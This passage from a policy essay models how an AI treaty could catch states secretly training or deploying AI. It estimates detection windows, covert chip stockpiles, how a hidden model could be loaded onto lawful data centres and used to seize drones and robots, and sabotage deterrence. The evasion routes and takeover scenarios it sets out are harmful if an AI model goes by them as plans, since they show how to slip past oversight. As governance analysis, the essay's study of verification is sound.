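Here W is the length of the window and R is the time governments need to respond, both in years. With one discovery a year on average and three months to respond, a six-month window leaves three months in which a discovery is useful, and q is 0.22. A three-year window leaves two years and nine months, and q is 0.94.

The next table gives q and the p that a 90% target then requires, with three months to respond throughout.

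| Response window | q, one discovery a year | Required p | q, one every four years | Required p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 90% | 0 | 90% |
| 6 months | 0.22 | 87% | 0.06 | 89% |
| 1 year | 0.53 | 79% | 0.17 | 88% |
| 3 years | 0.94 | 0% | 0.50 | 80% |
| 10 years | over 0.99 | 0% | 0.91 | 0% |

With a window of a year or less, the second chance lowers the standard for detecting training only a little. With a three-year window, it could in theory replace training checks altogether, but only if discoveries happen once a year. Nobody has measured that rate for covert models. Investigators traced the accidental intrusions of 2026 within days to months, but mostly because the companies responsible came forward.

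The zeros also rest on the assumption that every covert model would eventually be found. If 30% of the violators missed in training can never be found, q for the three-year window falls from 0.94 to 0.66, and training checks must again catch 71%.

Early detection doesn't help if governments respond too slowly. If the window is six months and governments need six months to agree on a response, q is zero even if monitors discover the model on its second day of use.

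### Plan A's estimate of more than a decade

The AI Futures Project has published probably the most detailed estimate of how long a hidden project would need. In its scenario, *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach the deal in 2029. Scott Alexander, who helped write parts of the scenario, considers a case on Astral Codex Ten in which China hides the 1.5% of chips that the deal fails to locate and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. He writes that, by the project's calculation, China would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage.

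Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, likewise report that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with open projects.

In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that the covert project in its story has about 500,000 H100e, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. Roughly half of the world's total is used for AI research, so open research has 200 times as much compute as the covert project.

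The published figures for hidden chips differ. Alexander's 1.5% of 200 million would be 3 million H100e, six times the number in the story. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, points out that in the scenario's main text, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%, or 2 million. The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates, with an 80% interval, that China could divert 0.1–1.4% of the world's total without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Its median is about 1.5 million, before allowing for later detection. The story's covert project is therefore small compared with these estimates, and a larger one would presumably need less time.

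The reader had asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do what an open race would do in about one. The reader calculated that the covert project would match top human experts around 2043 and reach superintelligence around 2044. The project answered that computing power is a key driver of progress and that the covert project would have very little of it. The gap in computing power would also widen. According to Hamamoto, the scenario has 60 billion H100e in the world by 2034, or 120,000 for each of the 500,000 hidden ones.

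The estimate assumes that the covert project can't add many chips after the deal begins and that algorithms improve slowly. Nearly all AI research would be public under Plan A, so the covert project could copy algorithmic improvements. The plan would therefore have most progress come from building more chips, which the covert project can't copy.

The project's members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they still describe their uncertainty as substantial. They are much more worried about covert projects if a deal begins after AI has started to automate AI research.

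The AI Futures Project expects a second chance to work. It thinks a covert project of this size would very likely be discovered by 2040 with today's kinds of methods, but it is more confident in what better methods could do. With reliable lie detectors and ways to check AI work without exposing secrets, it would be very confident that no covert project existed. Neither tool is ready for this use yet.

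### When the decade begins

The decade in this estimate starts when the state hides its chips, and the state spends much of it developing better models. The response window starts later, when the state first uses a covert model. If the reader's dates are right, superintelligence comes only about a year after a model that matches top experts. Rivals might have ten years to find the chips, but only the last year or two would come after the model on them becomes very dangerous.

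The length of the window also depends on what the treaty lets everyone else do. The AI Futures Project thinks a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A, because rivals would have advanced AI too. If the world had destroyed its chip factories and stopped developing AI, the same project might matter a great deal. By 2040 it might have made its algorithms ten to a hundred times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, while nobody else was close.

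### How better algorithms could shorten the window

A covert project with a fixed number of chips can still progress by using them more efficiently. If it needs a hundred times more effective computing power to reach a dangerous level, and algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, it needs about 11 years. If they improve threefold a year, it needs about four years, and if tenfold, two.

Some critics of Plan A expect the faster rates. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers will probably discover a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. This critic would restrict the publication of AI research, whereas Plan A would require it. Another critic doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. This critic imagines a company publishing a vague paper about making its model smoother to use. Academics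 notice that the model also seems cleverer, and rivals copy the technique before any agency finishes its inquiries.

A third commenter replies to the first that about 90% of algorithmic progress comes from techniques that work only at large scale. If so, most published improvements would do little for a small hidden cluster. Sudden changes of method are also rare, so they are a poor basis for a forecast, but one is more likely to happen during an agreement meant to last ten or twenty years than during a short one.

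The window could also shrink because of a feedback loop, in which each improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next. Take a project whose first doubling of efficiency takes a year:

| Each later doubling takes | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|
| 20% longer than the last | 26 years |
| As long as the last | 10 years |
| 20% less time than the last | 4.5 years |

In the first case, ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, while in the last, AI improves faster. Small differences between these two rates change the window by decades, and outsiders have little data on them. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic covers only one year, so it doesn't show whether later doublings will keep getting quicker.

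Some forecasts are much faster than Plan A's decade. In *AI 2040*'s version of an unrestrained race, as Hamamoto describes it, AI takes over programming in early 2030 and speeds up AI software research fivefold. Superintelligence arrives a year later, with research at 10,000 times today's speed. Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that he saw about a 50% chance of AI automating the whole research process by the end of 2028.

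Those forecasts are about companies with enormous numbers of chips. They can be roughly converted for a covert project if research speed is proportional to computing power raised to some exponent. If the project has a 200th of the companies' chips, research that takes them one year would take it about 14 years with an exponent of 0.5, or five years with an exponent of 0.3. But rival companies don't pool their chips. If the fastest company has only 50 times as many as the covert project, the same research would take the project about seven years or three years.

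This isn't the AI Futures Project's own method, and nobody knows the right power for research done mainly by AI, but it suggests that a decade is a reasonable guess rather than a cautious one. If secret use is discovered at a rate of once every four years, a treaty that relied on having ten years but got only three would need an 80% chance of detecting training, instead of none.

### A covert model moved onto lawful chips

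The owner can run its model on a small scale until it no longer needs to hide the model, then load it onto its country's existing lawful data centres. A terabyte of weights takes about 80 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, so the owner could supply thousands of servers within hours.

A covert project with 500,000 H100e would multiply its chips by about 240 if it took over 1% of China's agreed computing power in 2034. According to Hamamoto, China's agreed share under Plan A is 20% of the world's total, which would be 12 billion H100e that year. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines the owner first moving a few per cent of the chips out of reach of bombers, then taking over robots and drones. The researcher Tom Davidson calls such idle capacity "dry tinder".

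Rivals would almost certainly notice, because their monitoring equipment would stop transmitting or guards would turn their inspectors away. But if the owner needs a month to win and rivals need three months to respond, q for this step is zero even if detection is certain. Rivals would have to prepare their response in advance for detection to help.

Plan A tries to provide one through what the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so each country's forces could easily reach the other's data centres. If the deal collapsed, neither country could keep its chips. A shorter version from September 2026 also includes self-destruct switches on data centres.

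Other parts of the plan would slow a takeover. Astral Codex Ten describes data centres with outside connections so slow that copying out a model would take decades, and with searches of everyone who enters or leaves. These measures should stop a thief, but a government that has decided to seize a building on its own soil can send in soldiers to copy the model onto a drive. It would still have its drones and robots at home, although the plan would confine AI-assisted industry to special zones that other countries monitor.

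A great power seems very unlikely to agree to put its most valuable machines next to its rival's army. If it refuses, the window after a sudden expansion might be only weeks, and states would have to prevent the covert model from existing.

### Inspection and sanctions

Rivals would probably start with an inspection before an open break. An inspection could confirm a suspicion and lead to the chips being removed, though the owner could keep a copy of the weights. The accused government can also negotiate for months over who may enter and when, and use the model in the meantime.

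Sanctions leave the owner with both the model and the chips, so their main value is in deterring states from cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verification, describes a state's decision using the "covert adversary", a concept from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. A covert adversary is willing to cheat but wants to avoid being caught, so deterrence depends on the likelihood of detection multiplied by the harm that being caught would do to the state.

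In a simple version, a state cheats if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Let P be the chance that its rivals catch it. They deter it if

P × loss when caught > (1 − P) × gain when not caught

The loss needs to be only a ninth of the gain at a 90% chance, but more than a third of it at the 74% chance in the example of careful and careless violators.

Sanctions can still hurt a violator that rivals catch late, as long as its lead is modest. So late detection can deter, even though it doesn't count under Nitze's standard. But a state that expects to dominate its rivals doesn't expect them to be able to punish it once it does, so only the prospect of being caught earlier would deter it.

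### Catching up

Rivals could instead leave the agreement and train an equally capable model. Their speed would depend on what the treaty let them keep. The training run in the earlier example takes 87 days on 10,000 H100s. On a million H100s, which is 0.5% of the chips that exist in 2029 under Plan A, the computation would take less than a day. Preparing the data and testing the model would take much longer, but rivals might still catch up within months.

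Catching up would be far slower if a treaty had destroyed the chip factories. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, a commenter who favours such a treaty estimates that rebuilding the industry and training advanced models again would take 10–20 years. The commenter sees this delay as an advantage, because the race wouldn't restart at once if the deal collapsed. But if one side had secretly trained an advanced model, the other side would, by the same estimate, need a decade or more to match it.

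Delay is harmful because a lead compounds. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of two economies transformed by AI, one growing 150% a year and the other 100%. After ten years, the first is about nine times as large as the second.

Catching up also ends the limits the treaty was meant to keep. One reader fears that if Plan A collapsed, dozens of laboratories might be able to build superintelligence, compared with perhaps one before the deal.

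### Sabotage and the threat of it

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter one another by threatening sabotage. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project. They could start by secretly corrupting its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on its power supply, and bomb its data centres if nothing else worked. Every state would expect this, so none would try to dominate the others. In a comment to the AI Futures Project, Hendrycks describes MAIM as a more general form of Plan A's mutual destruction and says about a third of the discussion of it concerns verification.

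A covert model is hard to target with such a threat. Rivals who infer its existence from a run of successful break-ins don't know which building to attack. If they find the building, they can destroy the chips there, but the weights may be on a drive somewhere else. Destroying the chips would still set the owner back seriously if the treaty controlled the supply of new ones, but much less if the owner could buy more or load the model onto lawful chips.

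Critics can also object that the threat makes mistakes more dangerous. States would have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance, and a government that misread a lawful project could bomb it. A violator with nuclear weapons might treat an attack on its data centres as the start of a war. But the threat may also fail to deter a nuclear power, which may not believe that another state would bomb it over ambiguous evidence.

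*AI 2040* estimates how much time sabotage could gain in a different setting, where the United States attacks China's known AI programme and continues its own. Hamamoto reports median estimates by Eli Lifland, a member of the project, for the time from AI that automates programming to AI capable of seizing control: about one year in a full race, two with cyberattacks and three with physical attacks. The project regards the risk of war as high and recommends against this course. Sabotage would presumably gain less time against a hidden programme.

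### Combining detection and response

The chance that use-stage detection prevents a lasting advantage is the product of three probabilities: that the missed violator can be found at all, that monitors find it in time, and that the response works. The next table combines them for a less favourable and a more favourable case. Both cases assume one discovery every two years on average and six months to respond. They also assume that monitors who catch a training run can get it stopped, which should be easier than neutralising a finished model.

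| | Less favourable | More favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Response window | 3 years | 10 years |
| Missed violators that can be found | 70% | 90% |
| Chance that monitors find them in time | 71% | 99% |
| Chance that the response works | 50% | 90% |
| Resulting q | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Required p for a 90% target | 87% | 49% |

The inputs are guesses, and the results differ widely between the two cases. In the more favourable case, monitors could miss half of all secret training runs and still meet the overall standard. In the less favourable case, the second chance lowers the share of training runs they must detect by only three percentage points, a difference too small to measure.

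In the less favourable case, a longer window helps less than a better response. Extending the window from three years to ten reduces the required p from 87% to 85%. Raising the chance that the response works from 50% to 90% reduces it to 82%. States could improve that chance by agreeing, before any violation, on which evidence triggers an inspection, how soon the accused must admit inspectors, and what happens to its chips if it refuses.
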